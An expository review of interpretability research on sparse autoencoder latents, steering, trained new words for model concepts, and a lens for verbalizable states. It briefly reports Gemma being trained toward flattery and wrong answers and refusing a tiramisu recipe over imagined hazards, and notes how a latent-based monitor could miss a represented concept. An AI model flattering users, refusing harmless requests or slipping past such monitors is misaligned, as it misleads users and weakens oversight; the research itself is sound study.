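- **Across contexts.** The state stands for the same thing in a children's story, a court judgment and a news report. To test this, researchers check what the state responds to in each type of text, and whether changing it has the same effect on the output.
- **Across retrained dictionaries.** Two SAEs trained on the same model contain the same latents. The test is to train the SAE again from a different random start and match the two sets of latents.
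- **Across dictionary sizes.** A latent in a small dictionary survives in a larger one. Researchers train SAEs of several sizes and check whether each latent reappears, divides into narrower ones, or stops responding to some of its cases.
- **Across models.** Two language models have states for the same thing. Their activation vectors may have different lengths, so researchers usually can't compare directions one to one. They can run the same texts through both models and compare when the states are active, or compare how the states in each model relate to one another.

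Retraining or enlarging an SAE's dictionary doesn't change the language model, so any difference in the results comes from the dictionaries. That difference is evidence against the model having stable concepts only if an SAE lists the model's concepts.

### How latents get their labels

Researchers usually ask a language model what the passages where a latent is strongest have in common, rather than reading the passages themselves. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, labelled latents this way for a model that turns each sentence into a single vector. They told GPT-4o-mini to classify a latent as "Unlabelable" if its sentences had no clear common theme, which reduces the risk that the model will invent one.

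To score a label, researchers can give it to a language model along with new passages and ask which ones activate the latent. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used 100 passages that activated each latent and 100 that did not. The average score was 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a quarter of the labels scored below 0.62. If the score is the share of passages the language model classified correctly, random guessing would score about 0.5.

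A wrong label can still get a high score. Suppose a latent responds only to cruelty but is labeled "violence". All 100 active passages are violent, so the scorer gets them right. If the 100 inactive passages are ordinary text and two are violent, the scorer gets 198 out of 200 right, for a score of 0.99. If the inactive passages are all about boxing matches and battles, violent but not cruel, the scorer gets every one of them wrong and the score falls to 0.5. Labels for fuzzy concepts are most likely to fail on borderline cases, which randomly chosen passages seldom include.

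### One latent in several contexts

One of Shin and Kim's latents responds to sentences about Ajax the football club, Ajax the warship and Ajax the hero of the Trojan War. It keeps the same meaning across these sentences if it stands for the name, but not if it stands for any one of the three. Another of their latents groups software called Rosetta with a school called Rosemont, which also looks like a response to spelling. A latent for "cruel" could likewise respond to "a cruel twist of fate", where nobody is being cruel. Stories that describe cruelty without using the word would better test whether the latent represents the concept.

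*Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) examines the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick* that begins "Whenever I find myself growing grim". In an SAE for a very small language model, four latents are noticeably active on this word. Each has one label from a person and another from a language model.

| Strength, as a share of the latent's maximum | Person's label | Language model's label, shortened |
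|---|---|---|
| 45% | "grow" / "grown" | Forms of "grow", especially for literal increases in size |
| 15% | Words predicting "me", "myself" or "I" (with a question mark) | First-person words, actions and the passage of time |
| 12% | Word endings with "-ing" | Verbs ending in "-ing" |
| 8% | Physical or body-related verbs | Physical actions and states involving force or effort |

The language model's label for the last latent doesn't fit, because growing grim takes no effort. Grindrod found that the passages where this latent was strongest contain verbs that apply to parts of the body, as in "his knees flexed". So the person's label was closer, and the latent does fit a sentence about a grim mouth. The latents describe the word's role in the sentence quite well, but they don't break its meaning into simpler parts, since the first latent alone covers most of what "growing" means. Grindrod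 chose this example because it was unusually easy to interpret. Most words activate more latents, including some hard to relate to the word's meaning.

### What a latent does in the network

A deeper objection to these labels is that a latent's meaning lies in its use in the network. A list of passages shows when a latent is active but not what later layers do with it. For example, some plural-noun latents in Pythia-70m had no effect on the verb. The same latent might also have different uses in different sentences, so no single label would be right for all of them.

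Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, tried to describe latents by their weights instead. A latent's encoder direction determines when it is active, and its decoder direction is what it adds to the reconstructed activation vector. Multiplying the encoder direction by the vector for each input token shows which tokens tend to activate the latent. Multiplying the decoder direction by the unembedding matrix, after a rescaling step, shows which output tokens the latent makes more likely. For example, one latent in Gemma-2-9B promotes "freezer", "refrigeration" and "ice".

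They counted a latent as semantic if its top ten tokens had similar spellings and similar vectors, and if its influence was concentrated on a few tokens. Using the decoder direction, they found that on average about a quarter of the latents in two Gemma-2 models met all three criteria. This figure depends on the thresholds, which they set at the median for a layer two-thirds of the way through each model. The criteria also admit latents that few people would call concepts, such as one that promotes "ex", "Ex" and "exh".

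Liu and Deng then tested the predictions by setting individual latents to zero. For comparison, they also zeroed a latent that did not meet the criteria but was active at the same position and had a decoder direction of the same length. Zeroing the semantic latent affected its predicted token more than zeroing the comparison latent did in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer.

Some other latents strongly affected which positions the next layer attended to. Removing them changed its attention far more than removing comparable latents did. A latent like this might be most active in passages about refrigeration even though its main function is to help the model find an earlier word, and the label "refrigeration" would leave out that function.

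Analyzing the weights can also miss meaning. Liu and Deng's method finds a latent's direct links to tokens and to the next layer's attention. If a model infers cruelty from a whole story and uses that inference several layers later, the latent that represents it might show neither link clearly. Failing their criteria is therefore weak evidence that a latent has no meaning.

### Steering one concept in many inputs

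Steering also tests whether a direction keeps its meaning across contexts. If a direction means cruelty everywhere, adding it should make every story crueller, unless the story is already as cruel as it can be. In 2024, Tan and colleagues tested steering directions for many concepts and found that a lot of them did not steer well. Even for a single concept, the effect varied between inputs.

An average can hide this variation. Suppose that steering along a cruelty direction raises readers' cruelty ratings by three points for seven stories and lowers them by two points for three others. The average effect is (7 × 3 − 3 × 2) / 10 = +1.5, even though steering had the opposite of the intended effect on three of the ten stories. A single demonstration is even less informative. When Shin and Kim removed an "Industrial Safety" latent from one search query, the original top result fell to ninth place,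 but this doesn't show that the latent works the same way in other queries.

Steering with a direction can affect some texts more than others even if the direction's meaning stays the same. A story that is already extremely cruel has little room to become crueller, and a recipe may have no place for cruelty. Reversals are harder to explain this way. If adding the direction regularly makes one kind of story less cruel, either the direction represents something else that is correlated with cruelty, or later layers use it differently in those stories.

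### Training the same dictionary twice

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on Pythia-160m, each with about 32,000 latents. They processed the same text in the same order and differed only in the seed, the setting that determines the random numbers from which training starts.

Latents have no natural order, so latent 12 in one dictionary might correspond to latent 9,000 in the other. Paulo and Belrose paired them with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same counterpart in both matchings and a similarity of at least 0.7 in each, which means an angle of at most about 46 degrees. Unrelated latents would rarely come that close, because random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly at right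 angles.

Only 42% of the latents were shared. Among nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. In an SAE with about 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Overlap decreased with SAE size and increased with longer training.

How often a model's latents recur also depends on the type of SAE. Earlier studies found that more than 90% of latents recurred in GPT-2, but they used smaller dictionaries and an older type of SAE that penalizes the total strength of the active latents. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with that type than with newer ones that keep only a fixed number of the strongest latents.

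Many of the latents without a counterpart still had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. Its nearest match in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. A latent that appears in only one dictionary may therefore represent a real pattern that the other dictionary missed or divided differently.

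Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up the activation space but does not give a complete list of the features the model truly uses. The evidence for this is strong because the model and data were the same each time. For the same reason, the result is not evidence that the model's own concepts are unstable.

### How strict the matching should be

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of training data instead of the seed. It compared SAEs trained on activations from 5 to 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. The table gives the results on Gemma-2-2B for ReLU SAEs, the older type, and BatchTopK SAEs, which keep only the strongest latents.

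| Type of SAE | Training tokens | Same counterpart in both matchings | Similarity also above 0.7 in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |

In the BatchTopK SAE trained on the least data, two-thirds of latents recur under the looser rule and one in fifty under the stricter rule. The stricter rule is better for questions about meaning. In one pair with a similarity of around 0.5, one latent responded to medical topics such as cancer and the other to mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with a similarity above 0.8, both latents responded to comparative adjectives and adverbs.

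Some of the looser agreement may come from how the SAEs were initialized. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the matched latents have the same number in both dictionaries, such as latent 2,782 in each. That would be very unlikely unless both SAEs started from the same random numbers. If they did, part of the match could come from that shared start rather than from the model. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about a study that matched latents across layers of Gemma 2, because all the SAEs in the collection it used had the same seed.

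The small SAEs reconstructed the activation vectors nearly as well as the reference, even when few of their latents matched, so good reconstruction is not evidence that an SAE has found the right latents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends that researchers report both how well an SAE reconstructs the vectors and how stable its latents are across seeds. Reporting both seems a minimum requirement for claiming that a particular latent is the model's symbol for cruelty.

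### Six latents or nine

A larger dictionary can change the vocabulary even when the seed and data stay the same. Suppose a model processes descriptions of coloured shapes, with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary can describe all nine combinations with six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape. A larger dictionary could instead have nine latents, one for each combination, such as "blue square" or "red circle".

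Training can favour the dictionary of nine latents because SAEs are trained to use few latents at once. Suppose the directions for "blue" and "square" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so a blue square has the vector (1, 1). The smaller dictionary needs two latents at strength 1, for a total strength of 2. A single "blue square" latent in the direction (0.71, 0.71) needs a strength of only 1.41. The single latent therefore gets a lower penalty whether the SAE penalizes the number of active latents or their total strength, but this approach requires a larger dictionary.

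A dictionary with seven latents might keep the original six and add one for a common pair, such as "red square". The "red" latent could then stop activating on red squares, because the seventh latent already covers them. This is called absorption. Paulo and Belrose take an example from Chanin and colleagues, in which one latent represents words that start with L and another represents the token "lion". The general latent may fail to activate on "lion". Grindrod describes a latent for women's names that becomes a latent for women's names other than Lily.

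A dictionary might have one latent for cruelty in general and another for cruelty to animals. If the second absorbed part of the first, the general latent would not activate on the story of the boy and the fly, and an overseer who monitored only that latent would miss the story even though the model had represented the cruelty. In the two-dimensional example, the vector for a red square still has a reading of 1 along the "red" direction when the "red" latent is at zero. So absorption can be a defect of the dictionary alone, and a probe on the original vector could still find the concept.

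### Which vocabulary is the model's own

Splitting also happens with ordinary categories. A small dictionary might have one latent for dogs, and a larger one might have latents for greyhounds, poodles and terriers. It is unclear which of these is the simple concept, because "greyhound" could be "dog" plus extra properties, or "dog" could be a summary of all the breeds. Anyone who says that each latent should have a single meaning has to specify how finely to divide meanings, and there does not seem to be one correct answer.

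According to Grindrod, Leask and colleagues found evidence against a single correct size for a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Small SAEs lacked latents that would have improved their performance, while some latents in larger SAEs could be broken down into latents from smaller ones. They concluded that there is no privileged set of latents. Grindrod considers this preliminary because it rests mainly on two SAEs.

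He also uses an analogy to explain why good reconstruction does not reveal the parts of a meaning. He imagines printing every English word on its own sheet of paper and cutting each sheet into ten vertical strips. Many strips would be identical, so the same strips could rebuild many different words. The strips are parts of the printed words but have nothing to do with what the words mean.

For coloured shapes, though, there are ways to test which vocabulary the model uses. If the model adds a colour vector to a shape vector, the change from a blue square to a red square should equal the change from a blue circle to a red circle:

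v(red square) − v(blue square) = v(red circle) − v(blue circle)

It also follows that the average vectors for the nine combinations span at most five dimensions, whereas nine unrelated vectors could span nine. The limit is five, not six, because adding the same vector to every colour vector and subtracting it from every shape vector leaves the sums unchanged. Real vectors are noisy, so a researcher would look for five large dimensions and four small ones, then check that swapping colours changes what the model writes as expected.

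A model might build most coloured shapes from parts but have a separate state for Red Square in Moscow, whose meaning is not red plus square. It might also build "cruel landlord" from its parts but have a separate state for "cruel and unusual punishment", a legal phrase with its own history. In that case, neither the small dictionary nor the large one would fully match the model's own vocabulary.

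### Latents that are active together

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, study how latents interact when they reconstruct a vector. Researchers usually measure interference by how much two directions overlap. Costa and Tolooshams point out that an overlap has no effect on the reconstruction if the two latents are never active together. They define the effective interference between latents i and j as

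I = ρ · π · M

where ρ is the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, π is the share of inputs on which both are active, and M is the average product of their strengths on those inputs. The numbers below are made up to show how this works.

| Cosine similarity | Both active | Average product of strengths | Effective interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Never | – | 0 |
| 0.1 | 20% of inputs | 4 | 0.08 |
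| 0.5 | 1% of inputs | 16 | 0.08 |

The pair with the most overlap has no interference, while the other two have the same total for different reasons. In experiments on Pythia-160m, overlap across the whole dictionary rose during training, but effective interference fell from its peak. How much remained depended on the design of the SAE. In designs whose encoder and decoder directions could differ, interactions between latents equaled 40% to 50% of the reconstruction's average squared length.

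These interactions are a reason to be careful with labels that describe one latent at a time. A latent's contribution to a vector depends partly on which other latents are active, and those may differ between a court judgment and a children's story. But effective interference does not measure meaning, as Costa and Tolooshams stress, and it changes when latents split. If a larger dictionary replaces one latent with two that are never active together, an interference of 0.08 with some other latent might become two values of 0.04, even though the language model is unchanged.

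### Meaning that depends on neighbours

Grindrod defends a form of holism, the view that a word's meaning depends on its relations to other words. On this view, a vector has no meaning by itself. "Cruel" means what it does in a model because its vector is close to those for "brutal" and "vicious" and far from the one for "Tuesday". Rotating the whole space would change every vector's direction but preserve these relations.

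Holism lets us compare models whose vectors have different lengths. Two models represent a word similarly to the extent that its nearest neighbours are the same in both. If the three nearest neighbours of "cruel" are "brutal", "vicious" and "heartless" in one model and "brutal", "vicious" and "strict" in the other, the models share two of the three. Grindrod extends this to latents, which he regards as further points in the network of relations rather than basic ingredients of meaning.

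Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that holism has no good account of similar meanings, since two words can be close in one space and far apart in another. Grindrod replies that no single space defines a word's meaning, and that each space represents the same network of relations more or less well. This reply works for clear cases, but it still requires choosing a set of words and a measure of distance. For a fuzzy concept, shared neighbours are a weak test of shared meaning. Two people can agree that "cruel" is close to "brutal" and still disagree about whether hunting is cruel, and so could two models.

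Grindrod argues that the midpoint between a latent for salt and one for air conditioning has no meaning, even though the space between them is continuous. He makes an exception for words such as "tall", whose boundaries shift by degrees. Cruelty may be another exception, because a point between "stern" and "cruel" could represent a kind of treatment that people recognize.

### A stable subspace with unstable latents

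The best reply to the results on seeds is that an unstable dictionary can describe a stable part of the model. Suppose that two latents in one dictionary have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two in another have (0.5, 0.87) and (−0.87, 0.5), which are the same pair rotated by 60 degrees. The best matching gives a similarity of only 0.5 for each pair, so neither latent counts as shared. Yet both dictionaries reconstruct the vector (1, 2). The first uses strengths of 1 and 2, and the second uses about 2.23 and 0.13. They disagree about the axes and agree about the plane. (Strengths in an SAE usually can't be negative, so a real dictionary would need more than two latents to cover the whole plane.)

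*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) tests whether this could explain the results on seeds. It uses artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features point in general directions, and the other 20 lie in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly but not the 20, although the planes they found were more alike than chance would predict. Ghosh and colleagues report that the same study found a similar pattern in real SAEs, where the unstable latents clustered in small subspaces that recurred across seeds. Those latents also contributed little to reconstruction or prediction.

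More training data does not solve this problem. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data will converge on the same latents under certain conditions. One condition is that all the best solutions contain the same latents. That condition fails if every rotation of a plane is equally good, so different SAEs can learn different axes however much data they are trained on.

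To show that a subspace is stable, researchers have to compare the subspaces themselves. One standard measure is

similarity = trace(P₁P₂) / r

where P₁ and P₂ are the matrices that project vectors onto two subspaces of r dimensions. It is 1 if they are the same subspace and about r/d for random ones in a space of d dimensions. For planes in 32 dimensions, chance is 2/32, or about 0.06. The comparison is informative only if the subspaces are small. In a model with vectors of 2,880 numbers, any 2,880 independent latents span the whole space, so two large groups of latents would match perfectly whatever they meant.

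A matching subspace could still hold different meanings in different contexts, so researchers would also need to test behaviour. They could train a probe for cruelty inside each dictionary's subspace and compare the probes on new borderline stories. They could also remove each subspace from the model and compare the effects. If the probes and the effects agree across seeds, the instability probably comes from the choice of axes. If the subspaces are no more alike than chance, the dictionaries have captured different things. If the subspaces match but a probe trained on children's stories fails on court judgments, the model itself may be inconsistent, or the probe may have learned something peculiar to children's stories.

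## Concepts that have no word: naming and translating what a model represents

People can make little use of a model's internal state, even a stable one, if they cannot refer to it. A model may have states that no human word describes, or that the nearest word describes slightly wrongly, and some researchers have proposed inventing words for them. Their experiments give good evidence that a new word can control a model, but much weaker evidence that the word stands for the same concept in the model as it does for people.

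### Three kinds of mismatch

- **People recognise a concept but cannot define it.** Good taste in furnishing a room is an example. Someone could teach it to a model with examples of tasteful and tasteless rooms. The teaching has worked if the model sorts new rooms as people do and is unsure about the same borderline cases. Neither side needs a definition.
- **A model has a concept that people lack.** In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol, which it went on to win. If a general pattern lay behind the move, nobody had a word for it. Communication succeeds here when a person can spot the pattern in a new position and play accordingly.
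- **Both have a concept but draw its boundary differently.** The Dutch word "gezelligheid" covers warmth, cosiness and sometimes friendliness in company, so "cosiness" translates only part of it. A model's standard for a good answer might overlap with a user's in the same partial way. The two sides don't have to agree on a boundary, but each should be able to predict where the other will judge differently.

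### The case for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that interpretability needs neologisms, or new words. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People and models divide up the world differently, even where they seem to share a concept.
2. To understand and control a model, people must be able to refer to its concepts and get their own across to it.
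3. Existing words have human meanings, so they either misdescribe a model's concept or need a long explanation every time.
4. A new word can refer to the concept briefly and combine with the rest of the language.

A new word could also guard against wishful thinking. Researchers found a single neuron whose activity matched the positive or negative tone of a text fairly well, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Because of that name, people may assume that the neuron tracks what they mean by sentiment. An unfamiliar name would remind them to check, as Drew McDermott's arbitrary codes did for hand-written programs.

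Hewitt and colleagues take the first step as a premise. They support it by noting that a meaningless change to a prompt can drastically alter a model's response, and they expect the gap between human and model concepts to widen as machines overtake people. The second point is weaker than it looks, because a machine could surpass people without new concepts. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) lists computing power as one source of superhuman ability, alongside new knowledge and new ways of reasoning with old knowledge. A chess program could beat everyone using familiar concepts if it looked far enough ahead. The experiments on typicality support a modest version of the premise, that human and model concepts overlap but don't match exactly.

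### Long descriptions in ordinary words

Even if the premise is true, new words may be unnecessary. People often explain unfamiliar things by combining familiar words, and they could do the same for a model's concepts. Hewitt and colleagues accept that it may be possible to describe any concept this way, but reply that the description could be long and cumbersome. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and they could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

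This is a good reason to want new words, but it doesn't support the claim in the title. If a long description is always available, people can understand AI with their existing vocabulary, though more slowly.

Concepts like good taste provide a better argument. Someone who has seen 500 labelled rooms may have learned something that no paragraph would convey, and a new word could stand for it. But the word would only name what the examples had taught, so a person who heard it without seeing the rooms would not learn the concept. Researchers can test whether a description can replace the examples.

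### Teaching a model a new word

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, ran such a test on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small language model from Google. Suppose the new word is "zib" and the concept is flattery. The procedure has six steps:

1. Add "zib" to the vocabulary as a text token, which gives it a new row in the embedding matrix. Copy the starting values from an unrelated word, such as "single".
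2. Have a stronger model write flattering answers to a set of questions, and pair each with the kind of answer Gemma normally gives. The researchers used 700 questions and 2,100 training examples for each concept.
3. Add "Give me a zib answer" to each question. Adjust only the new row, so that the flattering answers become more probable and the normal ones less so.
4. Use "zib" in prompts with new questions.
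5. Ask Gemma what "zib" means.
6. Replace "zib" in the prompts with Gemma's definition, and check whether the answers change in the same way. The researchers call this plug-in evaluation.

The training objective in step 3 rewards both a higher ratio of the flattering answer's probability to the normal answer's and a higher probability for the flattering answer itself. The second reward is needed because the ratio can rise even when the flattering answer becomes less likely. For example, if the flattering answer's probability fell from 0.02 to 0.01 and the normal answer's fell from 0.04 to 0.001, the ratio would rise from 0.5 to 10.

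Because the rest of the model stays fixed, prompts without "zib" produce exactly the same output as before. A correct definition in step 5 would be surprising, because the training data contain flattering answers but no statement that "zib" has anything to do with flattery. It would mean that the model can describe a pattern it has only been trained to produce.

### How well the words and definitions worked

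The researchers measured how much of the gap between Gemma's normal answers and the training answers each prompt closed:

gap closed = (score with the prompt − normal score) / (training score − normal score)

A score above 100% means the answers went further than the training examples. For the definitions, Gemma answered a questionnaire about each word, and a second model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, condensed Gemma's replies into one prompt. Gemma also suggested single-word synonyms.

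| Concept | New word | Long definition | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long definition did at least as well as the new word for four of the seven concepts, which supports the view that ordinary language is enough. However, the stronger model wrote the training answers in response to English instructions, so English could clearly express these concepts from the start. The same is probably true of five further concepts from the AxBench benchmark, such as island-related vocabulary. The new words scored between 1.87 and 2 out of 2 for expressing these five.

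The definition for "like" failed even though the habit is easy to describe in English. Gemma gave "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single" as synonyms for this word. Gemma's behaviour showed that it knew the pattern, but little of that knowledge appeared in its reports.

A high score does not guarantee a good definition either. The definition for wrong answers contained instructions to be confused or unhelpful, to reply with random words or characters, and to include misspellings. Such replies score high because the score measures how wrong the answers are, but they are only one kind of wrong answer. A person who read this definition would expect nonsense and might not recognise a fluent answer with a false date as an example.

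A new word can also help control a model when people already have the concept but English instructions don't work. In an earlier experiment, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim asked a Gemma model for answers of a certain length, such as 600 to 1,000 words, and none of its answers had the right length. When they replaced "ensure" in the instruction with a trained word, many more did. They also asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. Ten random guesses would include a given target 69% of the time, since 1 − (8/9)¹⁰ = 0.69, but Gemma nearly always answered 5 or 7 and had only about a 20% chance of finding the target even after 100 guesses. A word trained on varied answers made its guesses much more diverse.

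### Words that work but look wrong

When researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of a word it had been trained to associate with single-sentence answers, it suggested "lack", among others. They assumed this was a mistake, but adding "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The training answers averaged 1.2 sentences, so "lack" closed 65% of the gap between Gemma's usual length and the training length. Asked in this way for a tiramisu recipe, Gemma listed mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers and added "Repeat."

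The word also worked on Gemini-2.5-Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the same work, reports that explicitly asking for a single sentence does not produce the same terse tone. "Lack" may therefore describe the trained word better than the researchers' own label.

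But the term "machine-only" reflects the researchers' reaction to the word. Other people asked for "a lack answer" might guess that they were meant to leave things out. The transfer to Gemini is also limited evidence of a vocabulary that machines share, because Google developed both models.

Some of Gemma's odd synonyms may partly describe the existing word that each new word was copied from before training. The word for short answers started as a copy of "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The word for frequent use of "like" started as a copy of "single", which is close in meaning to "solitary" and "lone". Researchers could check this by training the same concept from several unrelated starting words and keeping only the synonyms that recur.

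The opposite failure also occurred. For the word trained on long answers, Gemma suggested "detailed", "extensive" and "lengthy", which people would accept. But asking for an "extensive" or "lengthy" answer closed only 11% and 13% of the gap, and asking for a "detailed" one made answers slightly shorter. A definition can therefore make sense to people or work on the model without doing both.

### Words for a model's own standards

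Most of these experiments taught a human concept to a model. To name one of the model's own concepts, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim had Gemma write several answers to each question and score them. They then trained a new word on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. When asked for an "extremely [new word]" answer, Gemma wrote answers that it scored at 3.8 out of 5 on average. The average was 3.2 when it was asked for an "extremely not [new word]" answer.

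The gap is small, partly because Gemma scores most answers 4. But the word also worked with "not", even though the word's training didn't include "not". When the request was negated, Gemma refused to give a tiramisu recipe and mentioned hazardous ingredients. Refusals were often its lowest-scoring answers, so people could use the new word to identify one of Gemma's standards and describe it in English.

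Hewitt and colleagues tried a harder concept: answers whose average probability under a stronger Gemini model is higher than a reference answer's. Unlike cruelty, this concept has an exact definition, and people can't recognise examples of it by reading them. The researchers trained a word for it, "likely", together with words for short answers and for answers containing many numbers. The "likely" word succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead.

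However, "likely" may have partly learned to mean "short":

| Words in the request | Answers that were short | Answers that were likely |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | 63% | 67% |
| Short | 74% | 72% |
| Numerical | 5% | 10% |
| Numerical and likely | 4% | 24% |

The word for "short" produced likely answers slightly more often than the word for "likely" did. The last two rows are better evidence that the word for "likely" has its own meaning, since adding it to "numerical" more than doubled the share of likely answers without making answers shorter. Without those combinations, a second word meaning "short" could easily have been mistaken for a new concept.

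### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

A person can also learn a model's concept without any word for it. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that could be taught to strong chess players. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning that it is useful for some task and contains nothing irrelevant, and assumed that each one corresponds to a direction in the network's activation space. The method has four stages:

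1. Find a direction v that satisfies constraints for a concept, which can come from a single position or from a sequence of moves. Among the directions that qualify, choose the one with the smallest ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. This favours directions with many zeros.
2. Discard directions that contain nothing beyond what the network's activations on human games already contain.
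3. Test whether another AI system with no knowledge of the concept can learn it and use it in a task. Discard concepts that fail.
4. Choose positions that illustrate the concept and show them to people, together with AlphaZero's moves.

In one such position, most players would capture on h5 with a rook and continue on the kingside, but AlphaZero moves its queen to c1 and begins to regroup its pieces on the queenside.

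Four top grandmasters took part. After studying AlphaZero's moves, all four were better at finding the moves it would choose, and their comments suggested that they understood its plans. This is fairly direct evidence that concepts were communicated, because the players had to apply what they had learned. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim cite the study as evidence that machine concepts can be alien but learnable, but it also complicates their case for new words, since the players learned from examples without needing any.

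The experiment had only four participants, and any improvement could partly reflect practice or a better feel for AlphaZero's general style. Teaching some players an unrelated concept would help separate these effects. The second stage compares AlphaZero with the games people have played, but players may know ideas that rarely appear in their games. Schut and colleagues report that many of the concepts combine familiar ideas in ways that depart from traditional principles. In those cases, AlphaZero may differ from people mainly in when it applies an idea they already have.

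### Finding the words a model is ready to say

Self-descriptions would be more trustworthy if researchers could connect them to the model's internal states. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method for finding states that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. The Anthropic researchers mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5.

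Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts from small changes. If one number in an activation vector changes slightly, the vectors in the final layer change too, both at that position and at later ones. The researchers calculated these rates of change and averaged them over positions and 1,000 prompts. The result is one matrix J for each layer, which they use as follows:

token scores = W · norm(Jh)

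Here h is the activation vector, norm rescales the result, and W is the unembedding matrix. The highest-scoring tokens form a short list of words that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. The calculation also gives each token its own direction in each layer.

Averaging separates a direction's general effects from those specific to one context. Suppose a small change along some direction raises the score for "spider" by 2 in one prompt and by 4 in another. The average effect is 3, so the lens connects the direction with "spider". If the same change raises the score for "bread" by 5 in one prompt and lowers it by 5 in the other, the average is 0 and "bread" does not appear. The lens would therefore miss a state whose connection to a word reverses between contexts.

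### Swapping a spider for an ant

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider. The lens found "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the readings for "spider" and "ant" and left the rest of the vector unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

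Across 50 prompts of this kind, the swap produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% of the model's depth earlier than swapping the answers. This suggests that the model represents the animal first and uses it to find the number, and that the swap does not succeed merely because the "spider" direction already contains some of the direction for "8".

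The researchers also tested whether one state could serve several purposes. They swapped the state for "France" with the one for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the answers changed to match. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when its strength was doubled. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers. These states meet some of the conditions for an internal symbol, but unevenly.

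The lens selects directions by their effect on words, so their effect on what a model reports is unsurprising. To test their role in reasoning more fairly, Gurnee and colleagues built vectors for concepts such as "China" without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the concept. They then split each vector into a part made from up to 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for about 10–15% of the variance, yet swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder worked in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers prevented the swap from changing the relevant lens readings.

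### What the lens leaves out

The lens directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations. Much of the remaining variance concerns syntax and bookkeeping, but some of it reflects information that people would have words for.

In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and "Victor Hugo" when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

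Another experiment used text with lines of a fixed width. The model broke its own lines in about the right place, although no numbers appeared in the lens. When asked how long a line was, it answered 46, and numbers now appeared in the lens. Changing the readings in the forties to the sixties changed the answer to 65 but didn't affect where the model broke its lines. A model can thus use information that it can't currently report, and a question can make that information reportable. This fits the finding by Xu and colleagues that an animal's size becomes easy to read once a prompt asks about it. It might also explain why Gemma could overuse "like" without mentioning it, although nobody has established that the two cases work the same way.

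A more basic limitation is that the lens has only one direction per token, so "prompt injection", a type of attack on language models, appears as "prompt" and "injection". The researchers suggest ways to extend it to phrases, but a concept that no short phrase captures may be spread over many tokens or not show up at all. The lens also gives a plain list, which could include "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they are related.

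The main results come from a company studying its own models, though it has released the code and a version for open models. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) is a commentary on the work by two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of human consciousness that inspired it. They note that the report changed partly in response to their questions, so their commentary is closer to a review than to an independent replication.

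### Control and shared meaning

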